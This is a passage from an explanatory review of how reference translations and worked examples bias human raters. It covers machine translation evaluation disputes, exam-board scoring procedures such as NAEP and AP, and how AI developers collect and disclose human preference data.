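Pairs of judges who shared a reference agreed more (average kappa 0.197) than pairs with different references (0.163). The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that judges strongly favoured translations whose wording resembled their reference.

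They illustrate the problem with a machine translation that read "But all this is beyond the control of you." The English is clumsy, but the meaning is clear. The table shows the score each group gave this translation, the group's average score for all 100 translations, and how closely those translations matched the group's references on BLEU, an automatic measure of shared words and phrases.

| Reference for this sentence | Score for this sentence | Average for all 100 | BLEU for all 100 |
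|---|---|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

The group with the most similar reference gave the sentence its highest score, although that group was the harshest overall. Differences in severity cannot explain the high score, so the example is stronger evidence than the four scores alone. Still, it is only one sentence, and Fomicheva and Specia picked it to make their point.

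The overall averages do not follow the same pattern. The highest average came from the group whose references were least like the translations, but if judges had simply rewarded similar wording, it should have come from the group whose references were most like them. Some references may have made the translations look worse for another reason, perhaps by including details that the machine had left out.

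The averages could also reflect differences in how harshly the judges scored, because each reference had its own five judges. These differences could affect the kappas too, since judges from a harsh group and a lenient one will agree less on exact scores even if they rank the translations identically.

The effect is also probably smaller for most sentences. Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences, out of 919, whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others, which made any bias easier to detect.

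Experience with the task may weaken the bias. Judges with the same reference agreed more than judges with different ones, but this gap was smallest for the 40th to 60th sentences. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that by then judges knew the task but were not yet tired, so they were better at recognising a correct paraphrase. They recommend training judges and splitting the work into smaller batches, though they did not test either remedy.

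### The reply by Ma and colleagues

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed these data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found no evidence of reference bias. They first objected to the confidence intervals around the two kappas. Fomicheva and Specia had used a method resembling the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a result varies. Their code drew only 50 samples of 20 pairs each, never picked the same pair twice within a sample, and made the intervals too narrow. When Ma and colleagues corrected these errors, the intervals for shared and different references overlapped.

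This correction removes the original evidence of a difference, but it does not show that there was none, because two averages can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap slightly. The corrected intervals are probably still too narrow, though, because the bootstrap treated the 190 pairs as independent when they all came from the same 20 judges. The kappas alone are therefore too uncertain to support either side.

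Ma and colleagues also argued that ordinary differences between judges could explain the gap between groups. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 0.76 points, but in one group, where every judge had the same reference, the most generous judge's average was 0.97 points above the harshest judge's.

However, this compares individuals with averages of five people, and averages vary much less. Within the four groups, the gap between the most generous and the harshest judge ranged from 0.55 to 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 between judges and about 0.15 between averages of five. Four such averages would typically span about 0.3 points by chance, and a span of 0.76 would be rare. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The references may have caused it, but Fomicheva and Specia do not report assigning judges at random, so the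 way they formed the groups could also have caused it.

In a new test, Ma and colleagues then asked professional translators to correct each machine translation using the original sentence but no reference. A corrected version differs from the machine's only where the machine was wrong, so a judge who compares the two has little reason to penalise a legitimate choice of words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored the machine translations from 0 to 100, in one run against these corrected versions and in another against an ordinary reference. Each translation's score was based on at least 15 ratings.

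Good translations rarely scored well against their corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference, as some would if ordinary references caused bias. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese–English translations and 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU, which depends entirely on similar wording, correlated with the scores against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. Human judges evidently recognise most paraphrases that automatic word matching would miss.

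Two translations stood out for scoring well against the corrected version but poorly against the reference. In one case the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine translated "a straightforward man" into Spanish as *un hombre sencillo*, a simple man, while the reference had *un hombre sincero*, a sincere man. Both renderings are acceptable. Ma and colleagues reasonably say that single cases do not establish a general bias, but in both cases the reference led workers to undervalue a good translation.

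The new test also could not detect a shift that affects every translation. Ma and colleagues standardised each worker's scores to the same average and spread before combining them. This removes differences in severity between workers, but it would also remove the effect of a reference that made every translation look half a point worse. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that a reference does little to change which translations people rank highest, but they don't show whether it changes how many translations reach a fixed standard.

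The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A reference might raise or lower scores overall, as the group averages tentatively suggest, while leaving the ranking mostly unchanged, as the correlations show. Researchers could test this by giving each judge reference A for half of the translations and reference B for the other half, then swapping the halves for other judges. Each judge's severity would then affect the scores under both references equally.

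Ma and colleagues (2017) reported no significant evidence of bias and did not compare good references with poor ones, but some later papers cite them for the opposite result. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, write that the study extended the finding of bias and that low-quality references made it worse. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, describe the study correctly.

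### Judging from the source

Fomicheva and Specia proposed dropping the reference and having people compare each translation with the original text. This source-based evaluation requires raters who know both languages. Ma and colleagues defended references mainly on the practical grounds that far more people can judge a translation in a language they already speak, and that working from the source takes longer. Raters who understand the source language to different degrees may also disagree more. Agreement among Fomicheva and Specia's bilingual judges was almost the same as among judges who shared a reference, with a kappa of 0.190, but there were only five bilingual judges.

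Source-based evaluation was already common when the dispute began. According to *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition, had used it since 2016 for translations out of English. This method removes reference bias because raters never see a reference. For the same reason, Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) had bilingual raters judge how accurately each translation conveyed the source, using a slider from 0 to 100. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites evidence that source-based ratings are also more reliable overall.

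But the choice may matter little for ranking whole systems. For *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators judged English–German systems both ways, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.90. This supports Ma's side, though the confidence interval was wide, from 0.55 to 0.98. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) still listed the question as unresolved.

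In a disputed result from the 2019 WMT competition, the best German–English system scored about as well as a human translator, which led to a claim that machines had reached human quality. Raters had judged both translations against a reference by another translator. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, found that the machine translation was much closer to that reference than the competing human translation was, with BLEU scores of 35.9 and 21.9 out of 100. Raters could therefore have penalised the human translator for choosing different words.

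Toral had two professional translators compare all three versions with the German source. They preferred the competing human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred it to the reference. The 2019 raters had therefore judged the competing human translation against a worse one, and Toral concluded that reference bias had probably contributed to the claim of human quality.

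Besides removing the reference, Toral replaced crowd workers and researchers with professional translators, showed them more of the surrounding text, and had them rank translations side by side. A third evaluator, who was not a translator, also worked from the source but preferred the machine's version to the competing human one by 66% to 19%. Expertise may therefore explain the reversal better than the missing reference does.

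By 2026, WMT had moved further from relying on human references. WMT (2026) announced that it would encourage translators to build that year's references by correcting machine output, and that many language pairs would have no human reference. It also planned a contrastive human evaluation, in which raters evaluate several translations at once (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). ESA stands for error span annotation, in which raters mark the errors in a translation and give it a score from 0 to 100.

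Contrastive evaluation replaces the reference with rival outputs. A decent translation may lose points beside an excellent one, as GPT-2's stories did beside human-written ones. Ma and colleagues showed translations one at a time partly to avoid this problem. The contrast may be useful if it helps raters notice errors, and organisers can spread its effects evenly by varying which systems appear together.

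### References weaker than the outputs

Participants in the original dispute assumed that the reference was at least a good translation. Kim and colleagues checked this in November 2026 using WMT competitions in which professional annotators had marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. The annotators did not treat the reference as correct, so it could rank below a machine translation.

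| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% and 36% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% |
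| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

(The English–German competitions in 2022 and 2024 had two references each.)

A human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Most of the pairs changed from year to year, so part of the decline could reflect different languages and translators. English–German is the best comparison because it appears every year, and its references fell from first place to sixth and ninth. The error rates are less comparable, since they also depend on how strict the annotators were.

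A reference can rank below machine translations without being bad. The English–Spanish reference had the lowest error rate in the table but ranked eighth, because the machines made even fewer errors or less serious ones. Its average penalty was 0.55 points, compared with 0.12 for the best system, GPT-4. Someone who checked GPT-4's translations against that reference would often have been comparing a better translation with a worse one.

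Even so, people can still improve on machine translation. In a sample of English–German translations from commercial localisation, described in *LocQE* (2026), annotators preferred the final, human-corrected version 61% of the time and the raw machine translation 14% of the time. Corrected machine output may also make a stronger reference than a translation from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an AI judge gave corrected translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations from scratch 13.3. The corrected translations may have been better, or the judge may just have favoured translations that stay close to the structure of the source.

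If organisers correct one system's translation and use it as the reference for all the others, they may also give that system an advantage. Ma and colleagues avoided this by giving every translation its own corrected version.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with references built entirely by machine. Seven models translated the WMT documents, and software chose the best version of each. The paper then ranked systems by how closely their translations matched these references, using an automatic measure of shared character sequences. Where a human translation also existed, rankings based on the machine-made and human references agreed about equally well with human ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.83 and 0.82, respectively).

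Such references can therefore replace human ones for ranking systems, at least on that measure. But GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of the references, came first in the automatic ranking and eighth in the human ratings. An early version of the selection software also chose about 145 documents in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, before Kanojia and colleagues added a language check.

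*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, October 2026) measured how large such an advantage can be, though for labels of personal data in customer-service messages rather than translations. The study automatically scored two annotators' labels for the same 2,628 messages against two references, the official answer key and a set of labels that experts had made from scratch.

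| Labels scored (F1) | Official answer key | Experts' new labels |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| Second annotator | 88.79 | 86.79 |

The first annotator scored 2.83 points higher than the second against the official key, but the two were level against the experts' labels. When the annotators had disagreed and nobody resolved the disagreement, the software that built the key had almost always kept the first annotator's labels, so the key was partly a copy of the work it was used to score. The first annotator's lead disappeared on the 135 messages where the key copied neither annotator, but Kulshreshtha and colleagues note that this sample is too small to prove that copying explains the whole effect. No human raters took part in the scoring, so the study measures how far a reference can move a score, not whether it biases people's judgement.

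### What a reference is still worth

A flawed reference lowers the scores of the best outputs most. Suppose a reference document answers 100 factual questions and gets 10 of them wrong. A system that answers all 100 correctly will match it on 90. A second system makes the same 10 mistakes and five others, so it gets only 85 right but matches the reference on 95. A rater who treats every mismatch as an error will prefer the second system. Adding raters would not help, because they would all share the reference's errors.

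The bias from even an accurate reference matters more as outputs improve. The correlation of 0.885 in Ma's Chinese–English test came from machine translations of very uneven quality, where large differences could outweigh a small bias. In the worst case, the reference caused all of the mismatch between the two sets of scores. The same bias would then have lowered the correlation to about 0.69 if the translations' quality had varied half as much. Random error probably caused much of the mismatch, so the real drop would be smaller. Even so, a test from 2017 offers little reassurance about comparisons between today's best systems, which differ much less in quality.

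Gain and colleagues argue that raters should judge accuracy against the source and use a reference only as additional evidence. One of their examples is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," in which the proposal could be either man's. If a translator had to choose and wrote that it was Mohan's, a rater who saw only that reference would mark a translation that said it was Ravi's as an error. With the source, the rater would know that both readings are possible.

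Raters who are shown both the source and the reference may still ignore the source. Ma and colleagues expected crowd workers to do this, since comparing a translation with a reference in the same language takes less effort. Some automated raters do something similar. When Gain and colleagues replaced the reference with an unrelated one, the score from COMET, a widely used translation metric, fell more than ten times as far as when they replaced the source.

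For other AI outputs, the equivalent of the source is the material the answer must be faithful to, such as the article behind a summary or the statute behind legal advice. A reference answer is still useful when raters cannot check that material themselves, or when a question has one verifiable answer. It can also help experts find mistakes if they check the evidence wherever the output and the reference differ. Scoring the output before opening the reference should help them do this. Trainees in frame-of-reference training follow a similar order, committing to a score before they see the experts' scores, but none of these translation studies tested it.

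## Records from exam boards and AI feedback programmes

Exam boards use worked examples on a far larger scale than any of the experiments do. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils in subjects such as reading, mathematics and history. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the government agency in charge, 128 people scored about 2.06 million written answers to its mathematics questions in 2022. Each person scored roughly 16,000 answers in under six weeks. Programmes of this size keep careful records of how people score. But every scorer normally studies the examples, so it is hard to separate the effect of the examples from that of the rest of the system.

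### From anchor papers to daily checks

NAEP chooses its examples before scoring begins. Staff select the anchor papers and the papers for practice and testing from 200 sample pupil answers that NCES provides for each question. A committee of teachers, subject experts and curriculum specialists uses the samples to refine the scoring guide, NAEP's name for a rubric. The samples can therefore expose gaps in the rubric, as a picture of a Chihuahua did for Pradhan's image labellers.

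Scorers need a university degree and work in teams of 10 to 12, each with a trainer and a supervisor. The trainer reads the question aloud, reads the description of each score level, and then takes the team through the anchor papers and the practice sets, in the order given in NCES's *Training Packets*. NCES requires the papers to come with notes explaining their scores. The team trains on one question at a time and scores every answer to it before moving on.

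For longer answers and some short ones, scorers must then pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers that cover the whole scale and include common answers. In some subjects, the sets also show a strong and a weak example of the same score. The pass mark depends on the number of score levels, and so do NCES's targets for agreement between scorers during live scoring.

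| Score levels | Exact matches needed to qualify | Target kappa between scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | Above 0.7 |
| 3 | 80% | Above 0.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 70% | Above 0.6 |

A scorer who fails may get more training, score on probation or leave the team for that question. Those who pass face further checks:

- Calibration sets refresh the training. In the procedure described in NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters*, the whole team scores the same five to ten answers after any break longer than 15 minutes.
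- Second scoring measures agreement. A second person rescores about 5% of answers in large assessments and 25% in small ones.
- Backreading means that a supervisor reviews scores already given. NCES's *Backreading* sets a target of at least 5% of each day's work, starting with scorers who struggled in training. If several people make the same mistake, the supervisor stops the team and retrains it with more examples.
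- Trend scoring looks for change between years. Current scorers rescore answers from an earlier assessment, and NCES compares the two sets of scores.

These checks can catch a careless scorer or a team that has drifted, but they could all miss a bias in the anchor papers, because the second scorer, the supervisor and, for repeated questions, the scorers from earlier years all learned the standard from the same papers. NAEP has a good reason to accept this risk, since its main purpose is to track pupils' performance over time, and a constant bias mostly cancels out when NCES compares one year with another. New anchor papers could make it look as if pupils had improved when only the standard had changed.

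Agreement also depends on procedure, even within one programme. NAEP's agreement figures for writing differed significantly between 2002 and 2007. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* attributes this mainly to policy changes, including no longer having two or more scorers discuss each answer to a difficult question. When scorers settle on a score together, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

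Raters of AI outputs can copy only part of this system. In 2022 NAEP had an average of about 7,300 answers per mathematics question, enough to justify a separate set of examples for each question. A rater of chatbot answers may see a new prompt with every item, so the examples have to come from other prompts. NAEP's writing test is a closer comparison because it uses a general six-point guide. NCES considers 60% exact agreement acceptable on a complex writing task like this one.

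### Correcting the scores instead of the raters

Worked examples are meant to align raters before they score. Statisticians can also measure how raters differ and correct the scores afterwards. Braun tested this in *Calibration of Essay Readers* (1986), during a live scoring session for the Advanced Placement (AP) programme, which offers university-level exams to American secondary pupils. Linacre gives the layout of Braun's data in *Essays.txt*, an example file for statistical software. Twelve readers used a scale from 1 to 9 to score essays by 32 pupils, who had each written on three topics. The scoring took four days, with two sessions a day.

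In normal scoring, a reader with a low average may be harsh or may just have received weak essays. Braun handed out the essays in a planned pattern so that readers' sets overlapped. This let Braun estimate the effect of each source of variation separately, without any reader having to score the same essay several times. If a reader turns out to be half a point harsher than average, half a point can then be added to each of that reader's scores.

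Braun concluded that this correction was a cost-effective alternative to having more people read each essay. For example, if real differences between essays make up 50% of the variance in scores, severity 10% and random error 40%, one reading has a reliability of 0.50. Removing severity raises it to 50 / 90, or about 0.56. An exam board would need 25% more readings across the whole exam to achieve the same gain, whereas the experiment that estimates severity needs only a small sample of essays.

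Statistical correction is therefore a direct alternative to worked examples for dealing with severity, and it has no risk of anchoring because readers see nothing new. Severity was also the main thing that benchmark texts improved in Bouwer's experiment. But statistical correction can't help when a reader's severity changes during the day, and it doesn't remove errors that all readers share.

Studies of AP scoring give different impressions of how much rater severity matters. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations*, judged inconsistency a much greater problem than severity. Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, calculated that correcting for severity would have changed the 1999 English literature grades of about 30% of pupils, nearly all by one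 grade. Both can be right, because a small correction can change the grade of a pupil close to a boundary. The 30% is also not the share of grades that were wrong, because a correction based on averages makes some individual scores less accurate.

### Drift during and between scoring sessions

Drift is hard to detect when each essay has only one reader, as in the AP exam, because a fall in a reader's scores could mean that the essays were weaker. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) used benchmark essays to measure drift. A panel of experienced readers agreed on scores for a set of essays, and the researchers gave copies to all the readers during the live session. They could then compare each reader's scores for these essays with the panel's at different times.

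Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for drift in scores from the 2002 AP English literature exam. Some readers' accuracy changed significantly during the session, and others changed how they used particular points on the scale. A supervisor who monitors only averages could miss the second kind of change, because a reader who stops giving top marks may keep the same average by also giving fewer low marks.

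Changes in scoring across years can have only a small effect on pupils. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research on repeated scoring by the company's raters. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, raters scored short English answers slightly more harshly over time, and essay scores drifted in both directions, depending on the trait. The combined effect was less than one point on tests with scales spanning between 432 and 582 points. This is reassuring, although the company has an interest in the result.

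None of this evidence shows that examples prevent drift. NAEP recalibrates its teams after lunch because it expects them to drift otherwise, but all teams follow this rule, so its records include no teams that skipped recalibration to compare them with.

### Accuracy in a live programme

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) used a much larger record, from an English test that about 1.7 million pupils in 11 US states and territories took in 2017. Raters studied a rubric, then anchor papers for each score, then practice sets with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the expert scores on at least 70% of the answers in one of two ten-answer sets. The answers in the study were short and earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and a rater who was two points off the expert score on any answer failed the whole set.

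During live scoring, about 5% of the answers had already been scored by experts, but they were not labelled as such. The 1,329 raters gave these answers 644,670 scores. Their scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to roughly 15 one-point errors in every 100 answers. Palermo then calculated where the differences in accuracy came from.

| Source of variation in accuracy | Share |
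|---|---|
| The rater's team | 0.7% |
| The question | 2.9% |
| The rater | 2.9% |
| The particular answer | 22.1% |
| Everything else | 71.4% |

Palermo thinks the small shares for teams, questions and raters probably show that training, qualifying tests and monitoring had worked. But the raters' share of 2.9% matters more than its size suggests, because any one score is usually either right or a point out, which creates a lot of variation that no rater could remove. Palermo's estimate of the variance between raters, 0.004, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A rater one standard deviation worse than average would therefore make about 22 one-point errors per 100 answers, and a rater one standard deviation better would make about 10, even though all the raters had studied the same anchor papers.

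Which answer was being scored mattered more than who scored it, as in HealthBench's grades. Answers with sophisticated vocabulary and varied sentences were harder to score correctly, as were answers from the youngest pupils. These features and the type of task explained only 13% of the differences in difficulty between answers, so most of what makes an answer hard to score is unknown. Anchor papers that clearly illustrate each score may help least with hard-to-score answers.

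Palermo found no overall drift, although individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day. Evening-shift raters were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters, while people working from home did about as well as those in scoring centres. Experience, higher degrees and current work as a teacher made no difference to accuracy. This is relevant to companies that pay extra for raters with credentials, although scoring short school answers requires less specialist knowledge than checking medical advice.

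Raters who scored higher on the qualifying test made slightly fewer errors later. Those who gave a score two points off on one set, but passed with the other, missed the expert score by an extra 0.02 points on average. The test may be more useful than these small differences suggest, because raters who failed it never scored live answers and so do not appear in the data.

Even so, a ten-answer test is a crude filter. A rater who matches the experts on 60% of answers in the long run has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten on one attempt, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in two. A rater who matches them on 80% would pass within two attempts 99% of the time. (These figures ignore the rule about scores two points off.) Palermo cites earlier studies that also found such tests unreliable, largely because they are short.

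### Why extra training helped more on one set of essays

Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new essay raters at work and measured their accuracy on essays with known scores. Raters must pass a test on calibration essays before they start scoring, and monitoring essays check their accuracy while they score. Accuracy improved with experience on average, though the rate varied among raters. An additional mentored training session raised accuracy on calibration essays by about 6% but had a smaller effect on monitoring essays.

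Choi and Wolfe's follow-up analysis supports the explanation that calibration had already kept out many of the raters who would have made the most errors, so extra training had less to improve in live scoring. Another possible explanation is that raters learned to pass the test without learning to score better.

To see how this can happen, suppose that, without extra training, half of the raters match the expert score 60% of the time and the other half 80%. Extra training raises the weaker half to 72% and leaves the stronger half unchanged. To start work, every rater must match the expert score on at least seven essays in a ten-essay calibration test.

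| | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on calibration essays (all raters) | 70% | 76% |
| Raters who pass | 63% | 79% |
| Accuracy on monitoring essays (raters who passed) | 73.9% | 76.4% |

The training improves accuracy by six percentage points among all raters, measured on calibration essays, but by only 2.5 points among those who go on to score, measured on monitoring essays. An exam board that looked only at calibration essays would overestimate how much more accurate pupils' scores will be. The training also makes a quarter more raters good enough to score, which results from monitoring essays alone would not show.

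In the first column of the example, filtering raises accuracy from 70% to 73.9% even though no rater has learned anything. If a study compared all applicants before training with only the successful ones afterwards, this increase would look like an effect of the training.

The gap matters for AI projects because many use a similar gate, as Lv and colleagues did. Better results on practice items would not guarantee that the labels used to train a model improve as much.

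### What AI developers disclose

AI developers disclose much less than exam boards, which publish their pass marks and checking procedures partly because their profession expects it. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Palermo cites, call for exam programmes to monitor the quality of human scoring and correct systematic errors.

Some of the most useful disclosures date from the first years of the technology, and current practice may be very different. OpenAI released the human comparisons from its 2020 summarisation project and the labelling instructions for its 2022 InstructGPT project, which Lambert still gives as a popular example of such instructions. Anthropic's early work on Claude, also from 2022, included a picture of the screen that raters used. Raters held a conversation with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes or rate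 the whole conversation.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. For the most widely used chatbots, even the balance between judgements by humans and by other AI systems is unknown.

Contracts help to explain the secrecy. Developers usually buy preference data from specialist companies, and according to Lambert the default terms often forbid them to publish it. The two sides agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and developers expect to discard more of the early data than the later data because of poor quality.

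That procedure differs from an exam board's in two ways that affect what agreement figures mean. First, the developer filters out data as well as raters, so agreement calculated only on the batches it keeps will look better than agreement across all the raters' work. Second, developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, which gives them a measure of success other than agreement with experts. This is useful if the tests of the model are independent of the raters' standard, but it is no safeguard if the tests favour the same long or confident answers that the raters have learned to prefer.

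Developers also want raters to compare outputs from the model they are currently training, or from closely related models, because different models tend to produce different kinds of output. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. An exam board can use the same anchor papers for years, but a developer that keeps the same examples that long may be teaching raters about mistakes its models no longer make. There is little public evidence on how often developers replace their examples.

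Lambert lists several biases that get into preference data, such as favouring longer answers, certain formatting, flattery, or answers that begin well. Many of these are not criteria that a developer would think to include in its instructions. Worked examples could reduce or strengthen these biases, and outsiders who haven't seen the examples can't tell which is more likely.

Recent work in medicine and other professions is more open, mainly because experts judge answers against explicit criteria. HealthBench's grades are detailed enough to show where physicians disagree, *LegalRewardBench* describes how legal annotators wrote its rubrics, and *OSReward* explains how reviewers settled disputes.

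A public rubric lets other experts object to a criterion, which they can't do with an unexplained preference. But the rubric doesn't include which experts the developer turned away, what examples the rest were shown, or how well they agreed before training. Readers need those details to work out whether high agreement came from the examples.

### Agreement after training on 30 examples

A study of surgical teaching shows how easy it is to read too much into a good result. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to develop six criteria for judging what surgeons say to trainees during operations. Each criterion has a five-point scale that describes behaviour at each level. Two raters who knew the field trained on 30 examples, then rated 30 other pieces of feedback. The table shows their agreement with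 each other, as weighted kappa, and GPT-4o's agreement with their average rating.

| Criterion | Between the two people (95% interval) | People's average and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.79 (0.46 to 0.91) | 0.72 |
| Actionability | 0.76 (0.55 to 0.88) | 0.79 |
| Urgency | 0.72 (0.52 to 0.85) | 0.68 |
| Reflection | 0.71 (0.42 to 0.87) | 0.74 |
| Clarity | 0.67 (0.47 to 0.82) | 0.75 |
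| Timeliness | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.58) | 0.54 |

The two raters agreed well on five of the six criteria. The training may have helped, but there was no untrained group to compare them with, and two people from the same field might have agreed just as well after only reading the scale descriptions. Some criteria may also be easy to apply, since most people can tell whether a remark is encouraging. The same raters agreed less on timeliness after the same session, which suggests that agreement depends heavily on the criterion.

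The intervals are also wide because there were only 30 items, and they cover only the uncertainty for this pair of raters. Another pair might have agreed much more or much less, whatever their training.

GPT-4o's two runs agreed far more closely, with kappas between 0.92 and 1.00, but the researchers had chosen a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer every time.

In a check that didn't depend on agreement, Kocielnik and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores for 4,210 pieces of feedback to predict whether trainees then changed what they were doing. Given one piece of feedback that led to a change and one that didn't, the predictions ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore capture something about feedback that helps predict whether trainees act on it. Because the test used the model's scores, it does not show that the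 examples made the two people more accurate.

To measure the effect of the examples, researchers could randomly assign several pairs of raters to train with or without them. Comparing the same two people's ratings before and after the session would require fewer raters, but any improvement might then be due to practice.

### Selecting raters who already agree

Selection can produce high agreement even if training has no effect. Suppose half of the applicants for a rating job prefer detailed answers, half prefer brief ones, and each follows this preference in 90% of choices between the two. Two applicants picked at random will agree 50% of the time. Applicants then take a test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 80%. The developer's experts prefer detail, so the detailed answer is always marked correct. About 96% of those who prefer detail will pass, and almost none of the others will. Two applicants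 who pass will agree 82% of the time.

If the developer also shows worked examples before the test, the examples may appear to have raised agreement from 50% to 82%, even though in this case they had no effect. Real examples probably change some people's judgements, so in most projects that both train and test their raters, the result will combine the effects of training and of removing raters who fail the test. InstructGPT's labellers were both trained and tested, and two of the nine anesthesiologists in Sinz's programme failed to qualify.

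Whether selection is a problem depends on the task. The test removes people who would have made mistakes if the detailed answers in the example are more accurate, but if the experts are wrong, it removes those who could have corrected them. Hiring more raters through the same test doesn't solve this. When the purpose is to learn what users like, the test excludes half of the users' tastes.

A developer could separate the effect of the examples from that of selection by having every applicant, including those who later fail, rate the same outputs before and after seeing the examples. An increase in agreement across all applicants can't come from selection, though it could come from practice. Comparing the successful applicants' scores before training with everyone else's would show how much of their agreement existed before the training. At a minimum, the developer could publish the pass rate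 beside the agreement figure, because 82% agreement means something different when nearly everyone passed than when half failed.
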